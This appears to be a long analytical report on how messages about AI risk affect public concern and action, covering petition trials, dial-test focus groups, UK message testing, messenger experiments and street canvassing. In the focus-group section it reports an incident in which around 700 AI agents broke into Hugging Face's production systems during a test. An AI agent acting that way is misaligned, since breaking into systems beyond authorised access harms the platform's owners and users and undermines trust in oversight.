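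## A British trial of which AI harms lead people to sign a petition

A British trial of March 2026 came closer to measuring action than the American message test, which recorded only which sentences people thought strongest. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI, measured how willing they were to act, and recorded whether they signed a real petition for AI regulation. People were most willing to act on environmental harms and least willing to act on human extinction. Over a quarter of participants signed the petition.

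Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* is the Lab's application for funding to run experiments of this kind. It describes a "mobilization gap": most people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and want stronger regulation, but few protest, press politicians or join a campaign. The Lab promised to advise at least two advocacy groups and brief at least five large funders on its findings, so it wants campaigns on AI to succeed, though that gives it no reason to prefer one harm to another. Its history might matter more, because its founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion and the Climate Emergency Fund is one of its recent funders. People who know climate campaigning well could unintentionally write a better text about AI's use of electricity than about extinction.

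### What a score of 14 means

The application describes a split-sample survey in which different people read about different harms, such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The Lab assigned people to harms at random. It also preregistered the trial, recording its plans in advance so that it had less room to pick out striking results afterwards.

The Lab combined its results into an index of willingness to act. The forum post that compared PauseAI's London protest with the Pennsylvania petition gives four of the index scores.

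| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index almost certainly measures each harm relative to the most effective one, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. The environmental harms scored exactly 100, and it isn't plausible that every reader was willing to do everything the Lab asked about.

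The size of the differences depends on what a score of zero means. Suppose 30% of people who read about the environment would write to their MP. If zero means that nobody would write, a score of 14 means that about 4% of those who read about extinction would. But if zero is the rate among people who read nothing, and that rate is 26.5%, the same score means 27%. Extinction would then be only three percentage points behind the environment, and neither message would have much effect. If the index averages several actions, a harm with a low score could also have done well on one of them.

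The petition is easier to interpret, since a signature is something people did. A quarter of the sample would be about 870 people. But this total combines all the harms, so it doesn't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. The application planned for eight groups. If the trial had eight of equal size, each contained about 430 people, and a gap of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be chance.

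The total also doesn't show how many signatures the messages produced, because some people would have signed without reading anything. A September 2026 Opinium poll, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, found that 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. A petition for regulation should therefore attract many signatures whatever people have just read.

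### Worry without action

If about seven in ten people want more regulation, and about a quarter sign a petition for it when shown one, many people must favour regulation but be unwilling to take even a quick action to support it. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples and different months. Signing a petition at the end of a survey is also one of the easiest political actions, and far fewer people would probably go to a meeting.

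*Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people in which seven in ten worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI, yet jobs scored well below the environment in the Lab's trial. This may be because people see retraining as their own responsibility, as many participants in Seismic's focus groups did. Retraining wouldn't help residents if a data centre pushed up their town's electricity bills.

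Changing people's attitudes may not be enough to close the gap. In two experiments with 14,779 people, researchers had chatbots try to persuade participants and measured their attitudes and behaviour. The chatbots raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. If the same is true of AI warnings, campaigners can't choose a message by how much it worries people.

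Extinction warnings may also lead people to act in ways that the petition couldn't measure. In the Opinium poll reported by LBC, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. Most of them had only cut down, and people are unreliable judges of why they changed a habit. But a person can use chatbots less immediately and without anyone else's help, and that may feel more useful than signing a petition, even though it puts no pressure on a government.

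### Anger, timing and concern for others

According to the forum post, the Lab found that three things turn concern into action. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on present harms than future ones, and on harms to others, especially people they feel responsible for.

The Lab had expected anger to matter, which makes the finding less surprising. Its article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) listed five ingredients of a successful movement, starting with grievances, which it summed up as anger. More importantly, the Lab could assign people to read about a harm but couldn't assign them to be angry. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may get angry at any story about AI and also sign any petition against it. Anger would then predict signing without causing it. To test whether anger causes signing, researchers could give two groups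 the same facts about a data centre and tell only one of them that the company had hidden its water use.

Timing may explain why the environment scored highest on the index and extinction lowest. AI already uses a great deal of electricity, whereas extinction lies in the future if it happens at all. But people are also losing jobs to AI and forming attachments to chatbots now, and those harms scored 58 and 38, so something other than timing must explain why they scored lower than the environment.

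An earlier experiment also suggests that a harm needn't be happening now to be persuasive. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compared several stories about AI. The most compelling story, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others came from news reports. The study was about concern rather than action, so it doesn't contradict the Lab's finding.

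Concern for others is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the scores, because extinction came last even though it would kill everyone a person feels responsible for, including their children. The forum post argues that a story needs a victim or somebody to rescue, and extinction leaves nobody. The nerve agent story supports this, because a single death apparently moved people more than the usual talk of billions of deaths. If that's right, a message's success depends on whether readers can picture the person harmed, and an extinction message might do better if it were about one family.

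Disbelief could explain the low score just as well, as it could in the American ranking. People who think extinction very unlikely would probably feel little anger about it and place it far in the future. If so, the three features might describe how people feel about risks they find believable, and adding anger to an extinction message would not help much.

With only four scores and three explanations, almost any account can be made to fit the results. The post suggests that harm to relationships would score much higher if the message were about children, which the trial didn't test, and notes that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. The news also affected the answers. The Lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in people's written comments in the week when the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, producing sexualised images was at its peak.

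### Why jobs came first in the American test

Jobs ranked first in the American test, but that test had no environmental theme, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The harms included in both tests ranked in much the same order, with jobs ahead of extinction in both countries.

The tasks also differed, because the Americans compared harms directly, whereas people in a split-sample trial read about one harm and then say what they would do about it. Suppose Dana reads a sentence about jobs and another about a data centre. She might sincerely pick jobs, since everyone she knows worries about work. But she might still sign a petition after reading only about the data centre, and do nothing after reading only about jobs, even if she agreed with every word.

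National differences could also play a part, since Britain and the United States differ in how easily employers can dismiss people and how much support dismissed workers get. But low concern can't be the explanation, because seven in ten people in the King's College survey were worried. The trial came five months after the American test, and AI was in the news throughout that time.

Running the Lab's trial in the United States would be the cleanest way to settle this. The Lab's application on Manifund included an American arm, but according to the forum post, no representative American study has yet tested which harms cause people to act. Until one does, American campaigners can use either the American ranking, which didn't measure action, or the British trial. If they only want signatures, the trial seems a somewhat better guide because it measured whether people acted.

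### What an environmental message changes

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, examined the effects of environmental messages in more detail. They randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to read either a short text or nothing. Some texts described AI's environmental benefits, such as more efficient buildings, and others described its environmental harms, such as electricity use comparable to that of whole countries. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist, but the source made almost no difference.

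| What people rated | Change after the positive text | Change after the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 | −9.3 |

The negative text changed beliefs far more than it changed support for rules. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read nothing rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average, slightly positive, while those who read the negative text rated it at about −21. Average support for stricter rules, measured on the same scale, rose less than a fifth as much, from 41.7 to about 47, perhaps partly because most people already supported them. Even this small rise is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had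 predicted its direction and so used a one-sided test, which gave a P value of 0.027. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Readers of the negative text also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although the text was about energy. This is some evidence that concern about one harm can spread to the technology as a whole, which would help a campaign that starts with data centres. The readers also said they intended to use AI less, but they were no less inclined to buy a thermostat that runs on AI. They answered straight after reading, so some of the change may come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

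The positive text raised support for subsidies by 15 points, nearly three times as much as the negative text raised support for regulation. This comparison overstates the positive text's advantage a little, because the text was about energy efficiency in buildings and the subsidies were for just that. The result is still a warning for campaigners, because an AI company that faces complaints about electricity can reply that AI saves energy elsewhere, and the experiment suggests that people find this persuasive. Companies don't have an equally positive answer to the charge that their product might kill everyone.

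The experiment had no text about jobs or extinction, so it can't confirm that the environment is the most effective subject. It does show that environmental messages can shift opinion, though they affect people's beliefs more than their views on policy.

### The dispute over leading with present harms

The forum post uses the Lab's scores to argue that campaigns should lead with present harms. In Britain, AI companies and their allies have held over 530 ministerial-level meetings, outnumbering all other voices by 8.7 to one. Lobbyists do best on technical questions that few voters follow, so the post argues that safety rules will stay weak until politicians fear losing votes over them. Extinction warnings haven't produced that fear, but local harms have started to. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres, and their opposition stalled over $156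 billion of planned construction in 2025. In New Mexico, a first-time candidate who opposed a $165 billion project won her primary in June 2026.

One objection is that campaigning on these harms builds support for the wrong rules. People who are angry about electricity bills want cheaper electricity, or the data centre moved elsewhere. Parents want age limits, and workers want retraining or severance pay. A company could satisfy all of them and still build a system that nobody can control. Supporters who joined over water use may also feel misled if they learn that the organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

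The post accepts part of this. It says that concerns about data centres, children and jobs are a long way from the safeguards that the most powerful systems need, and that the link between the two is its least proven claim. It proposes that the public make AI impossible for politicians to ignore, while specialists write the rules. Both kinds of harm would call for many of the same tools, such as tests before release, incident reports and independent oversight.

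Its main American precedent is privacy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, California's legislators passed a privacy law in seven days so that a tougher proposal would not go to a public vote. Voters later strengthened the law, and about twenty states have copied it. This shows that a law can grow from one scandal, but this one is still about personal data. Going from a law on data centres' water use to one on testing for dangerous capabilities would be a much bigger step.

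The post also gives two counterexamples to its argument. Years of protest after school shootings, including the one in Parkland, Florida, did not produce the federal gun control that protesters wanted. COVID-19 did more visible damage than any AI system has, yet governments lost interest in reform as life returned to normal. The author replies that AI, unlike a virus, will keep spreading through the economy, so pressure for reform will last. That may happen, but people also get used to things that are always present.

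People may support rules that go beyond the harms they are worried about, although both sides tend to assume they won't. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants supported six different policies, including a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Over a quarter of the Lab's participants signed its petition, which was for AI regulation rather than cleaner data centres, although most of the harms in the Lab's plans had nothing to do with extinction. A campaign could therefore talk about harms that people can see and ask for rules that also cover less visible ones. This seems more promising than hoping that a law on chatbots or electricity will lead to broader regulation.

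Researchers could easily test this by randomly varying both the harm people read about and the petition they then see. Suppose 30% of people who read about the environment sign a petition for some kind of AI law, compared with 20% of those who read about extinction. If the figures for a petition asking for safety tests on the most powerful systems were 28% and 19%, leading with the environment would be the better choice even for someone who cares only about extinction. If they were 12% and 18%, the critics would be right.

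## What made warnings believable to conservative and liberal focus groups in summer 2026

The American research firm Engagious presented a case for worrying about catastrophe to the same focus groups in which it found support for six AI policies. In July 2026 it used warnings from the heads of AI companies, and conservatives didn't find the case convincing. In August it replaced the warnings with a real incident, and participants began to find the risk plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) attributes this change to the incident, but Engagious also changed the script in other ways. A larger British study used a similar method, and two experiments have varied the source of a message about AI.

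### How a dial test works

In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial up when they like or believe what they hear and down when they don't. Researchers plot the average reading to see which sentences raised or lowered it. In a focus group, they then ask the participants why.

Suppose a receptionist named Dana starts with her dial at 50. It rises to 70 when the speaker says companies should report accidents, and falls to 40 when the speaker says AI could help someone make a virus. The fall might mean that she finds the claim silly, or that she believes it and hates the idea. The dial would fall in either case, so researchers need the focus group discussion to interpret it.

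Engagious held its first round of focus groups on 28 and 29 July and its second on 13 and 20 August. Both rounds included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

### Company leaders in July, a break-in in August

Engagious expected that a speaker would have to start with people's existing worries to earn the credibility to introduce catastrophic risks. The script therefore began with problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then covered the risks that people might in future use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and that AI might eventually threaten humanity by itself. It ended with proposals for government.

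In the July script, the reason given for taking the future risks seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though Musk had backed Donald Trump in 2024.

While Engagious was rewriting the script, details of a real incident became public. Gradient Institute's *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape* recounts that during a test in July, around 700 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a major platform for hosting AI models. The August script replaced the three men's warnings with this story. Most participants hadn't heard it before, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed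 real.

An incident might be more convincing than a warning from an executive, who may have a product to sell and is asking listeners to trust his judgement about something that hasn't happened. The break-in was a real event that embarrassed the company responsible, so it is harder to dismiss as advertising, although it also shows how capable the agents are.

But participants knew about the break-in only from the script, so they still had to trust someone's account. That account was also an early one, since the last groups met on 20 August, six days before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the independent investigation listed in CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. A campaign that relies on a recent incident risks losing credibility if investigators later correct the details.

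Engagious published only a two-page summary, without dial scores or the number of participants. If each round had one group of each kind, with eight people per group, then it had 32 participants, only 16 of them conservatives. A few talkative sceptics in July could have made the difference between the rounds look much larger than it was.

The rounds differed in other ways besides the incident. The August script acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced one of the arguments about present harms. Participants had also seen a few more weeks of AI news by then. Engagious could isolate the incident's effect by playing half of a new sample the July script and the other half the same script with only the company leaders replaced.

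The test is also worth repeating now that more people know about the break-in. Some of the effect in August may have come from surprise, which would wear off. Familiarity could equally help, because listeners who have seen the story on the news don't have to take the speaker's word for it.

Engagious doesn't name a client or say who paid for the groups. It calls the case for safety rules a "compelling narrative" and the optimistic case the "opposition script", so the client probably wanted arguments for regulation. Such a client would not have wanted the July script to fail with conservatives, so the client's preference wouldn't explain that result.

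### Science fiction and the order of the argument

After the August script, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks this may be because the script mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which gave people something familiar to compare the risk with.

Some campaigners have worried that such comparisons make them look foolish. Admitting the likeness could work like a two-sided message, with the speaker raising the obvious objection, that this only happens in films, and then answering it with the July break-in. The July script had no such answer, so the admission might have been useless or even harmful there. Because Engagious introduced the admission and the break-in together, it isn't possible to tell from these groups whether the admission helped.

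The focus groups also didn't test whether it is better to begin with present problems. Engagious went into the research with that order in mind and reports no group that heard about catastrophe first. Beginning with present problems wasn't enough by itself in the July round, when conservatives heard about jobs and children before catastrophe and still didn't believe the catastrophe warning.

### Specific rules, and a word that worked better than "dumber"

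Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation. They distrusted bureaucracy and disliked the idea of "more regulation", but were more receptive to specific rules. The August script proposed that the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, and that companies report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. It also called for tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

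Liberals liked the specific rules too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Conservatives worried more about China. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The prospect of a treaty may address their concern better than more evidence of danger would.

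The July script also claimed that AI was making people dumber. This did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they did worry about its effect on children's education and development. In August Engagious instead said that AI was dehumanizing, which scored much better, slightly more so among liberals. Perhaps people took the original claim as an insult. "Dehumanizing" is also vague enough for listeners to read their own complaints into it, which would raise its score without showing what worried them.

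Participants didn't believe the optimistic script's claims that AI would bring rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, or that it would solve the problem of its own energy use. Nor did they see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The energy result is surprising because Brodeur and colleagues found that a text about AI saving energy made readers much more positive about AI's environmental effects. Their text described particular savings in buildings, which may be easier to believe than a general promise.

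Engagious says the optimistic script contained many weak arguments. The same team apparently prepared the arguments for both sides, and an AI company with a large advertising budget would probably make a better case for its products. The result therefore doesn't show that people would resist a real industry campaign.

### Five messages in Britain

Diffusion, a research and strategy practice that works with governments, advocacy groups and companies, tested messages on a much larger sample. Its director, Daniel Stone, published the results that June in *The UK AI Compass* (2026). The study combines five focus groups with a survey of 2,911 UK adults from December 2025, well before the Hugging Face incident. Philanthropic funders paid for the work, and Stone says none of them influenced what he examined or found.

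Respondents listened to recordings of five messages, each arguing for a different AI policy, and moved a dial between 0 and 100, where 50 was neutral. After each message, they also rated how persuasive it was. Stone sorted the respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. The table shows the range of these groups' average scores.

| Message | While listening | Afterwards | Average afterwards |
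|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies get consent and pay for creative work | 60–62 | 66–84 | 75.4 |
| Give a regulator power to test AI systems and switch them off | 59–61 | 61–79 | 72.7 |
| Give workers and unions a say in how employers use AI | 57–60 | 64–79 | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control and prevent runaway risks | 53–55 | 63–77 | 70.4 |
| Make the UK a leader in trusted AI | 64–66 | 60–75 | 67.1 |

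The warning about runaway AI came fourth, but it scored only five points below the top message, and all six groups rated it above neutral. The comparison with neutral is useful because the American message ranking and the British petition trial, in which extinction came last, gave only relative scores. A message could score poorly in them even if people found it fairly persuasive. However, every message in the table averaged between 67 and 75, so respondents may have rated everything generously. A call to keep AI under human control is also milder than a warning that everyone could die.

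The message about leading in AI had the highest scores while people listened and the lowest average afterwards. Its score fell by four or five points in two of the six groups and rose in the other four, with the largest rise among people optimistic about the market. Stone's conclusion that hopeful messages without a concrete plan "collapsed on reflection" is therefore too strong for this message.

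Ratings of the other messages rose by much more after they ended, but not all of the increase comes from reflection. The "While listening" scores average the dial over the whole recording, including the seconds before the speaker had made an argument. By the end of the message about a regulator, the dial had already reached 72.2, and people rated the message 72.7 afterwards. Their opinion seems to have improved as the argument went on and changed little once they had time to think.

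Much of that improvement came when the speaker stopped describing the risks and proposed the regulator. Over 12 seconds, the dial rose 11 to 18 points in every group. Like Engagious' results, this suggests that people respond well to a specific rule. But they may also have been relieved to hear any solution, since dials tend to drop during bad news. When the message about workers described companies replacing British staff, the dial went below 50 in two groups. Stone thinks these people were objecting to what the companies were doing. That may be right, but people who found the claim exaggerated would also have turned their dials down.

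Stone says the best messages named someone responsible, described a concrete harm and offered a remedy. The Hugging Face story fits this pattern because it has a company, a victim and rules that might have prevented the break-in. But Stone drew the pattern from five messages, each on a different subject, so the message about creative work may have won because of how it was written or because people already sided with artists.

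### Words that put British listeners off

The message about workers opened with a patriotic appeal to British workers, and the dial rose 12 points in the first ten seconds, the fastest start of the five messages. Some people in the focus groups hated the opening. A former lecturer said it was "designed to appeal to the flag shaggers", a British insult for showy patriots. In two later sessions with professional, ethnically mixed participants, five of the nine people rejected it for much the same reason, though most of them still agreed with protecting workers. A campaign that listened only to these professionals would have cut words that the wider public liked, while the dial alone would have given it no reason to change them.

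Experts objected to different things. A senior engineer disliked the proposal to "audit" AI systems and wanted the message to call for specific tests, public incident reports and the withdrawal of systems proven to cause harm. Most listeners probably wouldn't have noticed the difference. Blunt language did well with the wider sample. Dial ratings rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds when the message about creative work called using people's work without payment "robbery".

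Stone also asked people to describe AI in their own words. About 24% of their images compared AI to a brain or body, and 22% to a machine. Only 2.3% treated it as a journey, the most common image (25%) in a small collection of 465 examples from politicians, executives and other elites. Stone argues that leaders should use the public's images to persuade people, but nobody tested a message about machines against the same message about journeys.

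The British results also raise a doubt about admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Stories such as robots running the world made up 18% of the images of AI given by the Alarmed Populists, one of Stone's six groups. That was more than one and a half times the national share. But 97% of the group were already worried about AI, so mentioning *The Terminator* may suit people who are already afraid but do little to convince anyone else.

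Another group, the Disengaged Traditionalists, often saw AI as fake. One person described it as "fake news and doctored pictures". Two thirds of the group were over 55, and only 31% had used AI. Stone suggests telling such people that regulation would protect them from corporate hype. A campaigner who warns about extinction can't easily use that message, because the warning depends on AI being, or becoming, extremely powerful. That campaigner might do better to start with an incident in which AI did something impressive and frightening.

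Stone's survey may also explain why real incidents matter. More than half of respondents were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of nuclear weapons or help create biological ones, but they thought these outcomes less likely than the loss of privacy or of low-paid jobs. People like this need a reason to think a catastrophe could happen, rather than a description of how terrible it would be. Engagious believes the break-in provided that reason.

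### Whether the speaker matters

The August script replaced the company leaders with different evidence, which changed both what people heard and whom they had to believe. The Engagious groups therefore don't show that company leaders are poor messengers. To test that, a researcher would have to attribute the same words to different speakers.

Brodeur and colleagues varied the source of their texts about AI and the environment. A text about AI's heavy use of electricity lowered readers' rating of AI's environmental effect by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news media. Of the many outcomes they measured, the source reliably affected only how much people preferred a fridge that runs on AI. With so many outcomes, that could easily be chance. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which four kinds of messenger did equally well.

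Speakers may still matter in warnings about extinction. The news version reported on scientists' findings, so readers may have trusted both texts as they trust science. Comparing a scientist with the head of an AI company, or a speaker from the listener's own party with one from the other party, would be a harder test. Readers can also believe a claim about electricity without trusting anyone's predictions.

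A Chinese experiment comes closer. Zhang (2026), in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, recruited 635 adults in April 2026 and showed each a mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants then rated how credible it was and how much they feared AI. Zhang has released the data and a description of the design but appears not to have published any results yet.

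With about 106 readers per source, Zhang could expect to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two sources, roughly the effect of credible sources in the meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues. Smaller differences would probably look like chance. The results may not carry over to the United States, where trust in governments and companies has a different history.

Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with statements from well-known people, without naming the speakers. They wrote the study, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, for the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group that opposes blocking states' AI laws. Pope Leo XIV's call for developers to exercise moral judgement had the most support, with 60% of voters agreeing. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against ordinary workers had 44%.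 The investor Marc Andreessen's description of AI as perhaps the best thing civilisation has created had the least support, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

This shows how people respond to the words when they don't know who said them. The Pope's statement probably did well because few people would object to moral judgement, so the result isn't much evidence of his influence. The statement would still be a good starting point for an experiment. If 60% agreed with it when it was anonymous and 68% agreed when they saw the Pope's name, his name would have added eight points. The same test could show whether Hawley's name gains more support among Republicans than it loses among Democrats.

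The public's view of AI scientists may also affect how people hear their warnings. Researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt that AI scientists are prudent. A scientist who warns about AI might share the field's poor reputation, or might stand out as one of the few who are being careful. The researchers asked about scientists as a group, so their results don't show which is more likely.

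In 2023 Moss said an experiment testing the speaker's effect would be fairly simple to run. Three years later, nobody appears to have published one that compares responses to the same extinction warning from a company leader, an independent scientist and someone outside the field. The polls that followed the companies' own warnings in September 2026 measured the public's reaction, but they can't isolate the speaker's effect because everyone in the country could hear the same speakers.

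### Plans to train trusted messengers

Some communicators want to find and train speakers whom sceptical people already trust. Ben Matthews, who runs a digital marketing agency for nonprofits, has proposed a body called Common Signals to do this for AI. He modelled it on Climate Outreach, a British organisation that studies how different groups think about climate change, then provides tested messages and trains people to deliver them. Common Signals would take no position and would offer its findings both to people worried about present harms and to people worried about extinction.

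Matthews is seeking up to $58,000 for a six-month pilot with about 2,000 American adults, or $12,000 for a smaller version. Nobody had offered any money by August 2026. The pilot would group people by their values, test several messages and ask which messengers they trust. He would publish the results openly, and training would come later. He admits he has never run a national survey organisation and isn't an AI safety insider, so he plans to hire a specialist for the analysis.

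The pilot's sample may be too small for what Matthews wants to know. If the pilot divided 2,000 people into seven groups and showed each person one of six messages, fewer than 50 people in each group would see any one message. The Existential Risk Observatory had about that many people per news item, too few to rank the items reliably. Matthews would count clear differences between groups as a success, but with samples this small, some large differences would appear by chance. Showing each person several messages would help.

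Faith leaders could also deliver warnings. *Introducing Hokmah*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, proposes working through religious institutions and says their networks of trusted messengers reach more than 65% of Americans. It cites Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, released in May 2026, as a sign that religious communities are already worried. This makes them a plausible audience, but a congregation that trusts its priest on moral questions may not trust him on technology.

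Asking people whom they trust won't settle that either. Someone might name doctors in a survey and still learn nothing new from a doctor's warning about AI. The Common Signals pilot could test this at little extra cost by adding a randomly chosen speaker's name to its planned messages.

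## What happens when AI risk comes up in conversation

Unlike people in a dial test, someone who hears about AI risk from a campaigner on the street or a relative at dinner can ask questions, change the subject or walk away. Researchers have studied these conversations much less than articles and videos, and most of the evidence comes from volunteers who wanted to persuade the people they were talking to.

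In spring 2026, one such volunteer canvassed in Manhattan for Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress who was known for supporting AI regulation. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours for various campaigns since 2020, including around five shifts for Bores in the previous month. Canvassers usually find out what a voter cares about and connect it to the candidate. This volunteer instead brought up AI, and about 90% of voters stayed for the whole conversation. The volunteer had four to eight conversations an hour that they counted as persuasive, meaning that the voter seemed at least 15% more likely to back Bores and either took a leaflet or left a name and zip code.

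Voters were willing to discuss whether people could lose control of AI and whether companies were racing ahead with systems they didn't understand. The volunteer had expected to hear the objections from 2025, that AI is a bubble or only predicts words.

The volunteer's 90% figure counts only people who had already stopped. If 100 people walk past, ten stop and nine of those talk, the volunteer can truthfully report 90%, even though the other 91 never had the conversation. PauseAI's *Flyering Guide*, which draws on the group's own street campaigning, says more people refuse a flyer than take one.

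Readers of the volunteer's account also disputed what the voters had agreed to. One argued that, to most people, losing control of AI means that companies and governments will use it in ways ordinary people can't stop. A voter who says "nobody controls this stuff" could mean that, or that AI might take over. Another reader found that strangers mostly asked whether AI would take their jobs and whether it would take over the world like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, but that they took the question about jobs more seriously. The volunteer replied that the aim was never to agree on the odds of extinction, and that talk of everyone dying soon would only discourage people. The account is therefore better evidence that voters will discuss dangerous AI than that they will discuss extinction.

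Another Bores volunteer, Tom Smith (2026), estimates in *Gears for political races* that canvassers had about three meaningful conversations and gained 0.1 to 0.3 votes an hour. Canvassers he asked said they persuaded about one person an hour. Smith's estimate is lower because some voters say what the canvasser wants to hear, some would have supported Bores anyway, and some volunteers exaggerate. The first volunteer's figures imply at least 0.6 to 1.2 votes an hour, roughly two to four times what Smith expects from a good canvasser.

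The successful conversations that Smith describes had little to do with catastrophe. A friend of his did best by telling voters that one of Donald Trump's biggest donors was funding a group that was spending $10 million against Bores. This took about 30 seconds, and the friend guessed that it raised the chance of a vote for Bores from 45% to 70%. A Frenchman at a farmers' market objected that Bores's AI law was too burdensome, then softened when the friend explained how little it required. Corrections didn't always work. When Smith pointed out that a newspaper "article" attacking Bores was a paid advertisement, the woman holding it became defensive and insisted that the newspaper was respectable.

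Bores lost the June primary 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The race also focused heavily on Israel and attracted a lot of outside money, so the result is weak evidence of whether talking to voters about AI helped him.

### Doorbells, parks and a bicycle trip

Two other people, who weren't promoting a candidate, also asked strangers about AI. *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* describes their 101 face-to-face interviews in New York and New Jersey, about half at people's front doors and most of the rest in parks. Around ten were in Spanish. Of the 96 people who gave an opinion on superhuman AI, only two thought companies should develop it under current rules or as fast as possible. The others wanted stricter regulation or didn't want it developed at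 all.

The interviewer is unusually frank about how easily the interviews became biased. Reading out every answer option confused people, so the interviewer often waited for a reply and then offered the two or three closest options. Some people had never heard of AI and relied on the interviewer's description of it. Others asked who was behind the survey before they would talk, and may have worked out which answers were wanted.

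One question asked whether people would be more or less likely to support a politician who favoured "limits on developing more powerful AI". Some people who said they hated AI answered "much less likely". The interviewer thinks they remembered "more powerful AI" and forgot "limits". If so, a campaigner who uses a similar sentence on a doorstep could lose a supporter without either of them noticing.

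The second interviewer travelled from Chicago to Berkeley by bicycle and train, and summarised the conversations in *Recap of bike trip street interviews across America*. Most people were worried about AI or became worried once they thought about it. When asked whether AI might go rogue and kill everyone, they tended to say without much emotion that it sounded possible. They reacted far more strongly when asked to imagine a world where machines did everything and people were well provided for but nobody needed them, which seemed worse than extinction to many.

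That contrast is interesting because the American message ranking had no theme about losing a sense of purpose. But the recap gives no counts, and the interviewer led people towards some of the answers. The conversations often moved from AI already being smarter than the interviewee, to AI improving itself, to superhuman AI within 10 to 20 years, before the interviewer asked what would happen next. Someone who had accepted each step out of politeness would find it hard to then say that everything will be fine.

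The same problem affects what people said about the environment. Many complained about AI's water use but dropped the subject when the interviewer told them it wasn't a major concern. The interviewer concluded that their real fear was of change. But they may not have wanted to argue with a stranger. In the British petition trial, environmental harms also made people more willing to act than any other subject did.

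### Why worried people keep quiet

A campaigner or interviewer started all these conversations. Without a prompt, people may not mention a danger that worries them. TIME cites two studies, from 2015 and 2021, in which only 35% of Americans discussed climate change even occasionally. It describes a "spiral of silence", in which people who rarely hear about a subject become less likely to raise it themselves. There seems to be no comparable figure for AI risk, so applying the climate research to AI is an inference.

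One reason for silence is pluralistic ignorance, which means misjudging what other people think. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) examined it in two studies. People who knew that others were worried about climate change were more willing to discuss it than people who underestimated the worry. When Geiger and Swim corrected this mistake in the second study, concerned participants became more willing to talk. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the research involved 305 Penn State students, and that they kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming ignorant, not of being disliked.

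A larger study found a weaker effect. *What we think others think about climate change* (Sandra Geiger, Köhler, Delabrida and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. In the version Geiger published in 2025, people in every country underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Telling them the true figure changed very little, but made them slightly more willing to express their own views. Willingness to speak is the outcome that matters most for silence, but such a small increase may produce few extra conversations.

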